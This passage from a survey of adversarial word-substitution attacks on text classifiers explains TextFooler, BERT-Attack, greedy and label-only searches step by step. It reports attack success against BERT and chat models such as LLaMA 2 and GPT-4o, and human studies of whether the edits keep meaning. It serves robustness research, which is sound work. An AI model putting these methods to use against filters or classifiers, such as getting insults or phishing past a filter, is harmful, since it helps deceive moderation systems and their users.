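Suppose that for the last letter of "film", the gradient is −0.2 for "m" and 0.5 for "n". Changing "film" to "filn" should then raise the loss by about 0.7. A text of 500 characters with an alphabet of 70 allows 34,500 flips, and a single gradient gives an estimate for each, so the program doesn't have to run the classifier on every edited text.

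The same method works for words. If e_old and e_new are the embeddings of two words, the estimated effect of swapping them is

∇L·(e_new − e_old),

where ∇L is the gradient at that word's position. But this treats L as a straight line, and a word swap is a long step. Many networks contain units that output max(0, z), which is zero until the input z becomes positive. At z = −0.5 the gradient of such a unit is zero, so the estimated effect of any swap on it is also zero. A swap that raised z by 2 would really raise the output by 1.5.

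Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, compared attacks on a convolutional network, which reads a text through short windows of words. Each attack could change up to 20% of the words in a Yelp review. An attack that relied on gradient estimates alone changed the classifier's label for 9.1% of the reviews. One that tested each swap on the classifier changed 45.0% of the labels. Their own attack, which uses the gradient only to pick five promising words and then tests combinations of replacements for them, changed 55.9%, in about a quarter of the time that the one-swap search took. They left some random noise switched on inside the classifier, which is unusual and may explain part of this lead, because the noise can hide the effect of one swap more easily than the effect of five.

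### TextFooler and BERT-Attack

TextFooler, the 2019 attack by Jin and his co-authors, needs only the label scores. Take the review "The plot is thin but the acting is superb", and suppose that a classifier gives it a score of 0.92 for positive. (The scores in this example are invented.)

1. The program deletes each word in turn and queries the classifier. Without "superb" the score falls to 0.60, so this word has an importance of 0.32. Without "thin" the score rises to 0.97, which puts "thin" at the bottom of the list. The program skips function words such as "the".
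2. For the most important word, it looks up as many as 50 near neighbours in an embedding that places synonyms close together.
3. It discards candidates that are a different part of speech or that lower the sentence similarity too much.
4. It queries the classifier with each remaining candidate. If any of them flips the label, it keeps the one that makes the sentence most similar to the original, and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the score furthest and moves on to the next word.

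Here "splendid" might give a score of 0.85 and "grand" 0.66, so the program keeps "grand". If changing "acting" to "performing" then lowers the score to 0.45, the label becomes negative.

Skipping function words makes sense for film reviews, since "the" is little evidence of whether the critic liked the film. An attack on an attributor would have to drop this rule, because function words are among the attributor's main features.

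For a 200-word text, the deletions in step 1 take up to 200 queries. If the program then changes ten words and tests 50 candidates for each, it needs another 500, for a total of 700. The filters usually reduce this number. Jin and his co-authors averaged 166 queries for 20-word reviews, which is consistent with this calculation, because 20 deletions leave 146 queries, enough to test 50 candidates each for about three words.

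BERT-Attack, which Linyang Li and colleagues published in 2020, gets its candidate replacements from BERT, a model trained to predict missing words from their context. TextFooler offers the same neighbours for "runs" in "The film runs for two hours" and "She runs a bakery", whereas BERT-Attack can suggest "lasts" in the first and "owns" in the second. It also measures each word's importance by masking the word, where TextFooler deletes it. The method's weakness is that a candidate can fit the context but have the wrong meaning, as "bad" does when it replaces "good" in "The food was good". BERT-Attack leaves the original word in place while BERT generates candidates, which brings them closer to that word's meaning but doesn't guarantee synonyms.

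Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025), in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, ran BERT-Attack and TextFooler on the same BERT classifier for IMDb film reviews. Each attack changed the classifier's label for over 99% of the reviews. BERT-Attack changed fewer words than TextFooler (4.2% on average, compared with 14.1%) but used more queries per review (787, compared with 107).

### How close greedy search comes to the best attack

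TextFooler never changes a word again once it has replaced it. To be sure of finding the best attack, a program might have to compare every combination of replacements. In a 200-word text with 50 candidates per word, there are about 2 × 10³³ ways to replace exactly ten words.

Even when there are many possible combinations of swaps, an attacker can find the best ten against a linear classifier by sorting the swaps by their effects and taking the top ten. But Lei and colleagues prove that finding the best attack is NP-hard for classifiers in general. No known method solves every case in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the text's length, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

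Their proof uses subset-sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to exactly a given total. Suppose each swap changes a total by a different amount, and the wrong label's score peaks when the total is exactly 1,000. Anyone who could always find the best attack on this classifier could also solve subset-sum problems, which are NP-hard. The result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't rule out finding an effective but suboptimal attack on an ordinary review.

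Lei and colleagues also describe a condition under which greedy search must do fairly well. Let f(S) be the highest score for the wrong label that an attacker can reach by changing only words in the set S. The function f is submodular if it has diminishing returns:

f(S ∪ {w}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {w}) − f(T) whenever T contains all of S.

In words, adding w to the list of changeable words helps at least as much early on as it does later.

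Suppose that the attacker may change m words and that the best choice would raise the score by G. Before the first greedy step, the whole of G is missing. The m words in the best choice could together close this gap, so with diminishing returns at least one of them must close 1/m of it on its own. Greedy search takes the most helpful word available, so it does at least as well. The same argument applies to whatever gap remains at the next step. After m steps, the missing part is at most

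(1 − 1/m)^m × G,

which is always below G/e, or about 0.37G. Greedy search therefore achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible rise.

This guarantee applies to scores, not labels. Suppose a label flips when the score rises by 3, and the best ten swaps would raise it by 4. For ten words the guarantee is slightly better, at 65%, but that guarantees a rise of only 2.6. Greedy search may do better than this, but it could also fail to flip a label that the best attack would flip.

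Diminishing returns also fail when two swaps have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a network has learned to treat "must see" as praise. Changing "should watch" to "must watch" or "should see" gains nothing, but changing it to "must see" gains a lot. A search that looks only one swap ahead finds no gain from either swap, so it has no basis for making the first one.

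Lei and colleagues prove submodularity for two simplified networks, including a recurrent network whose memory is a single number, with positive weights and an activation function that never falls and never gets steeper. But the recurrent network in their experiments had 512 memory units.

The other theorem covers a convolutional network whose windows don't overlap and whose final weights are never negative, attacked only with replacements that raise its internal responses. It seems to need one more condition, that each window holds a single word. Suppose only the highest-scoring window counts, and one window scores 5 and another 0. Two swaps in the second window add 3 each. Either swap alone changes nothing, because 3 is less than 5, but together they raise the result from 5 to 6. The second swap therefore gains more than the first, which contradicts diminishing returns. The theorem holds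 with one word per window and one possible replacement for each word.

None of the neural networks in this section's experiments meets these conditions. TextFooler also ranks the words only once, while the 63% guarantee requires comparing them again at every step. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether greedy search works on real classifiers.

### Kuleshov's experiments on reviews, spam and news

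The attack by Kuleshov and colleagues is fully greedy. At each step it tries up to 20 synonyms for every word in the text and keeps the swap that most raises the score for the wrong label. It stops when that score reaches 90% or when it has replaced half the words. On average it replaced about 10% of them.

The researchers trained four classifiers on 560,000 Yelp reviews: Naive Bayes, an LSTM (a kind of recurrent network), and two convolutional networks, one taking words as input and the other single characters. The table gives the percentage of reviews each classifier labelled correctly.

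| Classifier | Unedited | Random changes | Attacked directly | Edited to fool the LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 88.0 | 86.8 | 44.5 | 81.1 |
| LSTM | 94.7 | 94.5 | 33.2 | 33.2 |
| Word network | 94.2 | 94.7 | 34.5 | 85.2 |
| Character network | 94.9 | 93.1 | 49.8 | 91.0 |

The attack flipped the LSTM's predictions on about 65% of the reviews it had classified correctly. Random changes made almost no difference, so the errors came from the choice of words.

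Edits made to fool one classifier were much less effective against the others. Reviews edited to fool the LSTM lowered its accuracy by 61.5 percentage points, but lowered that of the other classifiers by only 4 to 9. This is striking because the attack tries to raise the wrong label's probability to 90%, well past the point where the label flips, which should leave some margin for differences between classifiers. Edits made against Naive Bayes transferred best, lowering the accuracy of the LSTM and the word network by about 14 points each. The character network was the hardest to fool with edits made for another classifier.

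The results for other tasks were less regular. On spam, accuracy fell from 97.1% to 15.1% for Naive Bayes and from 99.7% to 64.5% for the word network. Kuleshov and colleagues dropped the fluency limit for this task because many of the emails were already ungrammatical, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those for Yelp.

The size of the training set alone doesn't predict how well a classifier withstands attack. The fake-news classifiers were trained on only 5,300 articles, so if spurious tokens were the main weakness, these classifiers should have been easier to fool than the Yelp ones. The character network was easier to fool, with an accuracy under attack of 11.0%, and the LSTM was slightly easier, at 30.0%. But Naive Bayes kept an accuracy of 51.0% and the word network 79.6%, far more than on Yelp. These results don't refute the spurious-token theory, because news stories also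 differ from reviews in length and in how much evidence each word gives.

Some successful edits changed the meaning of the text, which they were supposed to preserve. Among the published examples, "the second worst thai food" became "the second largest thai food", and "republican Trump" became "republican Obama" in a news story. Such texts still count toward an attack's success rate.

The paper reports more than one accuracy for the Yelp LSTM under attack. Its main results give 33.2%, but a later comparison of search methods gives 5.9% for beam search and 10.9% for a search that first ranks words by importance, as TextFooler does. Lei and colleagues quote 24.0%, apparently from an earlier version of the paper.

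Kuleshov and colleagues don't explain the gap between 33.2% and 5.9%, but looser limits on the edits are a likely reason. They mention trying the attack without the fluency limit, with other beam sizes and with different caps on the number of replacements. For their gene classifier, which never had a fluency limit, the main result and the comparison both give 8.9%. If both searches in the comparison had the same limits, ranking the words only once made the attack 5 percentage points less effective.

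### Attacks with about thirty queries

Much of the later work tries to reduce the number of queries. Enhos and colleagues do this by moving most of the search to an earlier stage. They first attacked film reviews with a modified TextFooler and recorded which word swaps flipped the label. From these records they built two dictionaries, one for turning positive reviews negative and one for the reverse. The two have little in common. For example, replacing "brilliant" with "brainy" works against positive reviews, but replacing "brainy" with "brilliant" doesn't work against negative ones.

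Each swap in a dictionary has a score. The score is higher if the swap lowered the classifier's confidence, often flipped labels, and had a strong effect in a simplified local model of the classifier. It is lower if the swap changed the sentence's meaning. To attack a new review, the program applies the highest-scoring swaps that fit, stopping when the label flips or after 30 swaps. It then undoes any swap that wasn't needed.

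The attack changed the classifier's label on 99.70% of reviews, with an average of 27.49 queries. Of the earlier attacks in the comparison, E2A needed the fewest queries, with an average of 39.26. The target was a BERT classifier trained on only 1,000 reviews, which may have made it easier to attack than one trained on more.

The average also excludes the preparation, which involved at least 100,000 recorded attacks. The version that averaged 27.49 queries had adjusted its scores during another 2,000 attacks. An attacker who did all this on the target classifier would be very conspicuous. The more realistic test used a dictionary prepared on a similar model, with no practice on the target. This version needed 31.22 queries on average and flipped the classification of 97.73% of the reviews, so most of the reduction in queries remained.

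Query counts from different papers are hard to compare. For TextFooler on IMDb reviews, Jin and colleagues reported an average of 1,134 queries, while Enhos and colleagues reported 107. The reviews in Jin's test averaged about 215 words, so deleting each word once would take about 215 queries, twice the lower figure. The two groups must have split or shortened the texts differently, or counted queries differently.

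### Attacks that change one word

*Single Word Change Is All You Need* (Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing attacks often changed only one word, even though they could have changed more. This was true of 49% of TextFooler's successful edits to short film reviews and 17% of its edits to AG News items. Some words worked repeatedly, such as "online", which made a classifier label business stories as technology when added to them. The classifier probably relied on a real pattern rather than a spurious one, since technology stories do mention online services more often.

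To measure this, they define the flip capability κ(w) of a word w as the share of correctly classified texts whose label flips when w replaces some word in the text. They then measure a classifier's robustness as

ρ = 1 − the average of κ(w) over the whole vocabulary.

Calculating ρ exactly means trying about 30,000 words at every position in every text. For a BERT classifier, this took 197 hours on a graphics processor for the news items and 115 hours for the film reviews. ρ was 90.9% for the news items and 83.8% for the reviews, so a word picked at random could flip the label of about 9% of the news items and 16% of the reviews if the attacker put it in the right place. The most effective 0.1% of words could flip as many as 38.7% of the news items and 49.4% of the reviews. The calculation doesn't take meaning into account, so some of the changes that flip a label may turn the text into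 nonsense.

A faster method uses the same kind of estimate as HotFlip. The program puts a neutral mask at one position, calculates the gradient there and estimates the log probability of the correct label for each possible word w:

u(w) = log f(y | masked text) + ∇·(e_w − e_mask),

where ∇ is the gradient of the first term with respect to the mask's embedding. One gradient covers the whole vocabulary at that position. The program then tests only the words with the lowest estimates on the classifier. Starting from the mask worked better than starting from the original word, as HotFlip does.

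The resulting attack takes the 50 words with the highest κ and tries them at different positions in a text, keeping the version with the best balance of similarity and fluency. It changed BERT's prediction on 82.7% of the news items and 93.5% of the film reviews, compared with 65.2% and 72.4% for TextFooler. But its replacements only have to keep the similarity of the whole sentence above 0.8, so they don't have to be synonyms. Annotators judged that 13% of the edited news items and 7% of the edited reviews had lost their original label.

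Xu and colleagues also need the classifier's gradients to compute κ. They suggest that an insider could compile the list of powerful words and leak it to people who have no access to the model.

### Attacks that see only labels

Many online services return a label without the score that TextFooler relies on. In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) attack such classifiers by working backwards from a text that is already misclassified.

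1. The program replaces randomly chosen words with random synonyms until the label flips, and then restores as many of the original words as it can.
2. It picks one of the changed positions at random and proposes a different synonym there.
3. Without querying the classifier, it rates the new version on similarity, grammar, fluency and the number of changed words. It also considers how often changes at that position have flipped the label so far. A random draw decides whether to go ahead, with better versions having better odds.
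4. If the draw favours the new version, the program queries the classifier. When the label is still wrong, it tries to restore more of the original words. It then returns to step 2 until it runs out of queries.

Earlier label-only attacks settled one position at a time, whereas this one can return to any changed position.

Limited to 50 queries per short film review, the label-only attack flipped 90.7% of BERT's correct labels, while TextFooler, which uses BERT's scores, flipped 13.7%. TextFooler uses about 20 queries to rank the words, and testing replacements for the first word can use up the rest. The label-only attack changes many words at once, so it usually finds a misclassified text within a few queries and can use the rest to improve it.

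All the label-only attacks in the comparison began with step 1 and therefore had the same success rate. The new method made smaller edits, changing 14.0% of the words on average, while the others changed between 21.6% and 31.0%. With 400 queries for each of the longer IMDb reviews, it changed only 4.2% of the words and flipped 87.3% of the labels. The labels of news items were somewhat harder to flip, and 78.0% of them flipped within 100 queries.

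In the same experiments, TextBugger, a 2019 attack that mixes misspellings with synonyms, flipped the classifier's label on 32.6% of the short reviews within 50 queries, more than twice as many as TextFooler. But its misspellings helped raise the number of grammatical errors by 6.3%, compared with 0.8% for TextFooler.

### Larger language models as classifiers

BERT's standard version has about 110 million parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. Guo and colleagues also attacked two models with about 7 billion parameters each, LLaMA2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7b-v1.5, and a version of GPT-4o-mini that their paper calls GPT-4o. All three are old by 2026 standards.

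On short film reviews, the two 7-billion-parameter models, LLaMA 2 and Vicuna, withstood the attack little or no better than BERT. With 50 queries per review, the attack flipped about 90% of LLaMA 2's correct labels and more than 90% of Vicuna's. Against the GPT model, it flipped a little over 70% and had to change 19.8% of the words, compared with 14.0% for BERT.

The difference was clearer on longer texts. On Yelp reviews, with 200 queries each, the attack succeeded 97.1% of the time against BERT but at most about half the time against the GPT model. Successful attacks changed 8.2% of the words for BERT, 9.8% for Vicuna, 12.9% for LLaMA 2 and 22.3% for the GPT model, which is too much to call a small edit.

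These results don't show that size was responsible. BERT had learned the task from labelled reviews, while the chat models had very different training. The chat models also generate their answers with some randomness, so an occasional label might change without any edit. In a smaller comparison, Xu and colleagues found no consistent benefit from size either. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, was easier to fool with a one-word change on three collections of texts, but on film reviews the success rate was 73.2% against DistilBERT and 93.5% against BERT. To isolate the effect of size, researchers would have to train one design at several sizes on the same labelled texts and run a new search against each.

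Edits made to fool BERT often have little effect on a larger model. To check whether their attack had preserved the meaning of the texts, Guo and colleagues gave GPT-4o only edited texts that BERT had misclassified. GPT-4o labelled 94.7% of the edited Yelp reviews correctly, compared with 98.4% of the originals. For IMDb the figures were 91.9% and 93.3%, and for news items 87.4% and 89.4%.

Short film reviews were the exception, with GPT-4o's accuracy falling from 91.5% to 66.2%. But human volunteers chose the original label for only 70.4% of a similar set of edited reviews, which the attack had produced with 100 queries instead of 50. In a review of about 20 words, changing three words can change the opinion it seems to express, so many of GPT-4o's apparent errors may have been reasonable readings of the edited text.

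## Studies with human readers: whether the edited texts keep their meaning

An attack succeeds only if the correct label stays the same after the edit. Morris and colleagues give an example where it arguably didn't. TextFooler replaced "hardly" with "just" in a review that called a film "a ho-hum affair, always watchable yet hardly memorable". BERT classified the original as negative, with a score of 83.9%, and the edited version as positive, with 99.8%. The edit passed TextFooler's checks, so the new classification counted as an error. But "just memorable" is more favorable than "hardly memorable", so there was some reason for the label to change.

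### What the automatic checks measure

Attack programs try far too many edits for people to read, so they use automatic checks. TextFooler, for example, requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 between the embeddings of the old word and its replacement. It also requires a minimum similarity between the original and edited sentences, calculated with a sentence encoder. A grammar checker such as LanguageTool looks for errors, mostly with hand-written rules. Programs can also use a language model to reject words that are too improbable in context. Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, let a word's log probability fall by at most 2, so the replacement could be up to about seven times less likely than the original.

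Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, tested several of these checks on news items. They used WordNet, a database that groups English synonyms by sense, as their standard. WordNet lists both "commend" and "urge" as synonyms of "recommend", but only "commend" matches its sense in "I highly recommend it". On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, word-vector similarity scored 0.980 at separating synonyms from antonyms, but only 0.627 at separating synonyms with the right sense from those with the wrong one.

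Replacing words with their antonyms lowered the sentence encoder's similarity score by about as much as replacing them with synonyms. When Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words with random common ones, the score stayed roughly above 0.80, while the threshold used in attacks is often about 0.85. They also put an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms into each of 1,039 grammatical sentences, and LanguageTool reported an average of only 0.97 errors per sentence.

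An attack can therefore exploit the checker instead of the classifier. Morris gives an example from a task in which the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. The first sentence says that two bearded men sit side by side, and the second is "Two men are sitting down." When the second was changed to "Two women are standing down", its similarity to the original was still 0.93. The classifier correctly changed its answer from "follows" to "contradicts", but an attack program would have recorded the new answer as an error.

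To find out how common this is, Morris compared an attack that swaps in synonyms to fool the classifier with one that swaps in antonyms to fool the checker. The synonym attack succeeded more than twice as often at any similarity threshold, and he suggests that most published examples may be real classifier errors. But this assumes that the synonym swaps kept the meaning. Morris took his synonyms from WordNet, as does PWWS, an attack from 2019. Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 PWWS swaps and found that only 20% matched the sense of the original word, while another 75% were synonyms of a different sense.

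A checker can also fail because of how the program applies it. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust!*, noticed that TextFooler compares each new version of a text with the previous version, not with the original. Its minimum sentence similarity of 0.878 allows an angle of 28.6 degrees between the vectors for the two versions. After two swaps, the angle from the original can reach 57.2 degrees, a similarity of 0.54. When Hauser and colleagues compared every version with the original, TextFooler's success rate fell from 85.0% to 24.9% on news items and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp reviews.

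### Four questions for readers

Human studies ask readers up to four questions about an edited text: whether it deserves the same label, whether it means the same, whether the wording is natural and whether anyone would notice the edit. The answers can differ for the same edit. When TextFooler changed "a mildly entertaining 77 minutes" to "a marginally comical 77 minutes", it changed the meaning but probably not the label, since both phrases are faint praise. Morris and colleagues also note that replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but can change the correct label if the task is to tell modern English from Early Modern English.

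TextFooler changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction", which is still recognisable as praise but very oddly worded. A misspelling can avoid looking like an attack. *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025) gives the example of "gaced" for "graced", which a reader might take for an ordinary typo.

### Ratings of meaning

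In the first ratings of TextFooler, Jin and colleagues asked judges whether each edited text was similar to the original, ambiguous or dissimilar, and scored these answers as 1, 0.5 and 0. The average for short film reviews was high, at 0.91.

Morris and colleagues got a less favourable result by asking directly about meaning. They showed workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, the original and edited texts with the differences highlighted. The workers rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the changes preserved the original meaning, and each edited text received ten ratings. TextFooler averaged 3.28, and a 2018 attack by Alzantot and colleagues, which repeatedly mutates and recombines edited texts, averaged 2.70. Both were below the threshold of 4 ("Agree") that Morris and colleagues had set. They argue that asking about similarity makes these attacks look better,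 because people tend to call two passages similar when they share most of their words, even if their meanings differ.

They then looked for limits that would produce edits people accepted. They raised the minimum word similarity to 0.9 and the minimum sentence similarity to 0.98, and added a grammar checker, LanguageTool. Average ratings rose to between 3.94 and 4.18, but the attack's success rate fell from 86.6% to 10.6% on short film reviews, from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDb reviews and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp reviews. The limit on word similarity mattered most, since removing it raised success on Yelp to 74.6%, whereas removing the grammar checker raised it only to 5.8%.

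These lower figures don't show what share of the original edits were valid. The strict limits exclude some good replacements, since Hauser's raters accepted some swaps with lower similarity. The limits also let some bad replacements through. Chiang and Lee found that the stricter attack often just changed the form of a verb, because forms of the same word have very similar vectors and LanguageTool misses many of the resulting errors.

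Hauser and colleagues showed workers 100 individual swaps from each of four attacks on BERT, each within a short stretch of the surrounding text. The workers rated their agreement that the change preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 3.47 for TextFooler, 2.70 for PWWS, 2.55 for BERT-Attack and 1.85 for BAE, another attack that takes its replacements from BERT. Only 24% of TextFooler's swaps and 3% of BAE's scored above 5 ("Somewhat agree").

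From these ratings they estimated that between 96% and 99% of the successful attacks didn't preserve the meaning. They counted an attack as valid only if every swap in it was valid, and treated the swaps as independent. If p is the share of valid swaps and q(i) is the share of attacks that make i swaps, the share of valid attacks is

Σ q(i)·pⁱ, summed over i.

With p = 0.24, an attack has a 24% chance of being valid if it makes one swap, about 6% if it makes two, and about 1% if it makes three. Of all TextFooler's successful attacks, an estimated 4% or so are valid.

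Hauser and colleagues consider this generous, partly because readers are probably less willing to accept several changes together than each one separately. But good swaps may cluster in texts whose words have many close synonyms. If they clustered completely, 24% of the texts would contain only good swaps and the rest only bad ones, so 24% of the attacks would be valid. The standard is also strict, because a swap can change the meaning slightly without affecting whether a review is positive.

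The ratings also depend on the instructions. In a trial run, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved the meaning. They had apparently judged whether both words fitted the context, so the researchers added an explanation and an example to the instructions.

### Labels survive better than meaning

Kuleshov and colleagues had readers classify original and edited texts. The readers were about equally accurate on both and gave them similar scores for writing quality. A review can change in meaning and still be clearly positive or negative, so these results don't necessarily contradict the low ratings in the later studies.

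The largest study asked the same people several of these questions. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, recruited 378 adults to judge more than 3,000 texts. By their count, the original evaluation of TextFooler had two participants and that of Kuleshov's attack had five. The researchers ran nine attacks on DistilBERT classifiers for film and Yelp reviews, using texts of up to 50 words. Each participant first judged five edited and five unedited texts separately, and later compared four other edited texts with their originals.

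The table gives the results for six of the attacks. FGA is a faster version of Alzantot's attack. The ratings for meaning and clarity run from 1 to 4, where 4 is the best.

| Attack | Given the right label (%) | Meaning kept | Clarity | Suspected of alteration (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGA | 84.2 | 2.67 | 3.06 | 46.5 |
| TextFooler | 85.9 | 2.47 | 2.72 | 61.5 |
| Kuleshov and colleagues | 86.8 | 2.09 | 2.71 | 63.9 |
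| PWWS | 74.8 | 2.09 | 2.26 | 65.5 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1 | 2.07 | 2.40 | 63.9 |
| BAE | 55.4 | 1.70 | 2.64 | 50.6 |
| All nine attacks | 71.9 | 2.11 | 2.60 | 60.3 |
| Unedited texts | 88.8 | – | 3.44 | 21.4 |

Participants labelled texts edited by Kuleshov's attack almost as accurately as unedited ones, which agrees with the original study, but they rated the edits only 2.09 out of 4 for keeping the meaning. They labelled texts edited by BAE only slightly more accurately than chance. Many of the classifier's answers that were counted as errors may therefore have been correct.

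Readers gave 28% of the edited texts a different label, and Dyrmishi and colleagues treat all of these as cases where the edit changed how people understood the text. But readers also mislabelled 11% of the unedited texts, so the edits probably account for about 17 percentage points. Differences between attacks matter more than this average. For four of the nine attacks, including TextFooler, readers' accuracy wasn't significantly lower than on unedited texts.

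Their results on grammar are puzzling. Among the edited texts, readers reportedly found more grammatical errors in those they believed to be unaltered, and fewer errors as the number of changed words rose. LanguageTool detected more errors as the number of changes rose. Both of theereaders' results could be explained if the answers were coded backwards. The questionnaire asked whether each text respected the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant that it had no errors, but the analysis seems to count "yes" as an error. With the answers reversed, readers would have been more suspicious of ungrammatical texts, as one would expect.

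### Whether readers notice, and whether they need to

Even the smallest edit to a text is visible, unlike a tiny change to an image, so researchers disagree about what counts as an unnoticed edit and whether attacks need one.

*Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) treats imperceptibility as a requirement for text as well, and accepts automatic measures in place of human judgement. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) makes an exception for visible errors if the purpose is to make a classifier more robust. According to Tonni and colleagues, Chen and colleagues argued in 2022 that imperceptibility isn't necessary. Someone trying to get an insult past an offensive-language filter needs readers to understand the insult, but it doesn't matter if they notice the odd spelling.

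Morris and colleagues suggest a weaker requirement, that a reader who sees only the edited text shouldn't suspect an alteration. They apply it only in some cases. People who download an illegally shared document may know that someone has altered it to get past a filter, and not care, but someone who sends a phishing email has to fool both the spam filter and the recipient. Their position seems the most sensible because it takes into account whom the text has to deceive.

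Morris and colleagues tested whether readers could detect the edits by showing them edited and unedited film reviews in random order. Participants judged TextFooler's reviews to be computer-altered 57% of the time and unedited reviews 19% of the time. Overall they were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the edits were made under the stricter limits, accuracy fell to 58.8%. Later papers sometimes mistakenly give 69.2% as the share of edited reviews that aroused suspicion.

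In a study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants suspected that a program had altered 60% of the edited texts and 21% of the unedited ones. They suspected 87% of the edited texts whose meaning they rated "not clear", but only 26% of those they rated "very clear". When told how many words the program had changed, they found about half of them.

Tonni and colleagues collected 3,715 ratings of film reviews on a scale from 1 ("very confident" that a human had written the text without computer alteration) to 5 ("very confident" that a computer had altered it). Unedited reviews averaged 2.05 and edited ones 2.42. The averages for TextFooler (2.24) and Alzantot's attack (2.23) weren't significantly different from the average for unedited text. BAE had the highest average, at 2.68, although Dyrmishi's participants had found it less suspicious than TextFooler.

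The share of texts that readers suspected depends heavily on which ratings count as suspicion. If only ratings of 4 and 5 count, readers suspected 27% of the edited reviews and 17% of the unedited ones. If ratings of 2 and above count, the figures are 71% and 61%. Tonni and colleagues note that 71% is closer to Dyrmishi's result for edited texts. But Dyrmishi's participants suspected only 21% of unedited texts, compared with 61% here, so the lower cut-off doesn't make the two studies agree.

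People also disagreed about individual reviews. Of the 315 that three workers rated, only 43 received three identical ratings. In a smaller survey, Tonni and colleagues told participants that most of the reviews were altered. The average rating rose to 2.42 for unedited reviews and 2.64 for edited ones, so the warning made people more suspicious of both kinds and narrowed the gap between the two averages. Website readers get no such warning and may notice fewer alterations than participants asked to look for them.

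In *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) also asked people to compare 1,800 Trustpilot customer reviews with versions edited by TextFooler, with the changes highlighted. On a scale from 1 for "very close" to 5 for "very different", the average was 2.82, and only 10% of the pairs scored 1. Edits to names scored worse, averaging 3.12. In one of them, TextFooler changed cables imported from "the us and china" into yarn from "the us and porcelain". Changed names explained very little of the overall variation in scores, though, so a rule against editing names would remove some absurd results without solving the wider problem of edits that change the meaning.

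Some of the awkwardness may come from the task itself. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people tried to fool a classifier by replacing words in film reviews, under strict rules about keeping the text valid. They succeeded about half the time. Independent readers found the machine-made edits about as natural and grammatical as the human ones.

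### How much of the reported success survives

TextFooler has a success rate of about 87% on short film reviews, but how much of that remains depends on the standard its edits must meet. If an edit only has to leave the label unchanged, the rate barely falls, since Dyrmishi's participants labelled the edited texts almost as accurately as unedited ones. If a reader must also believe that the text is unaltered, the rate falls to about 37%, because Morris's participants accepted 43% of TextFooler's edits as real. Under limits strict enough for people to agree on average that the meaning is the same, it is 10.6%. If every swap must preserve the meaning, as Hauser requires, it would be 3% or 4%, though that estimate comes from news and Yelp reviews and depends on the independence assumption.

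When testing a sentiment classifier, the relevant criterion is whether the edited text keeps its sentiment label. By that standard, TextFooler exposed a real weakness in BERT, but we can't say that of BAE, however high its sentence-similarity scores. Claims that these attacks preserve meaning are much weaker, and a success rate measured only with automatic checks doesn't support them.

Rating studies can't show that a classifier is robust, because readers judge only the edits that a particular program found. Hauser and colleagues conclude from their ratings and tests with tighter limits that BERT is "a lot more robust" than attack research suggests. But a better search might find valid edits that TextFooler misses. Under Morris's strict limits, Alzantot's search method succeeded on 12.0% of short film reviews, compared with 10.6% for TextFooler's. The gain was small and took more than 160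 times as many queries, but both methods could only replace single words.

Readers also can't check every kind of label. In the Trustpilot experiment, the classifier predicted whether a man or a woman had written a review, and the attack cut its accuracy from 81.9% to 8.8%. People could judge how close the edited reviews were to the originals, but they couldn't reliably tell the writer's gender from the text.

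## What authorship attribution tests that other tasks do not

Who wrote a text, like whether its writer was a man or a woman, is a fact about the writer that readers often can't judge from the wording. For testing classifiers this is partly an advantage. With an edited review, researchers need readers to confirm that the right label is still the same. But editing can't change who wrote the original. If an editor turns every "whilst" in one of Madison's essays into "while", Madison is still the author of the original, and an attributor that names Hamilton is wrong about that. Nobody has to relabel the edited essay. (Readers still have to check that it means the same, because an editor who may write anything can easily hide the author.)

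The disadvantage of authorship attribution as a test case is that a faithful paraphrase may remove the evidence. A paraphrase preserves the meaning that a sentiment classifier uses, but it can change the style that an attributor measures. When an attributor fails on an edited text, the model may have missed evidence that is still there, or the edit may have left none for any model to find.

### A fooled attributor or missing evidence

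Comparing the attacked attributor with a hypothetical ideal one separates the loss of evidence from the failure to use it. The ideal attributor knows exactly how each candidate writes and how the editor edits, including how often. For an edited text x′, it names the author a with the highest probability P(a | x′), and no other attributor can be right more often. Let b₀ be its accuracy on the original texts, b its accuracy on the edited texts, and c the attacked attributor's accuracy on the edited texts. Then b₀ − b measures how much useful evidence the edits removed, and b − c measures how much remaining evidence the attacked attributor failed to use.

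Suppose Hamilton and Madison are equally likely to have written a text, the only evidence is a single "while" or "whilst", and each man uses his preferred form in 90% of his texts (an invented figure). The table gives the percentage of texts each attributor gets right.

| Edit | Attacked attributor | Best attributor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 90 |
| Swap the two words in every text | 10 | 90 |
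| Swap them in a random 75% of texts | 30 | 70 |
| Write "while" in every text | 50 | 50 |

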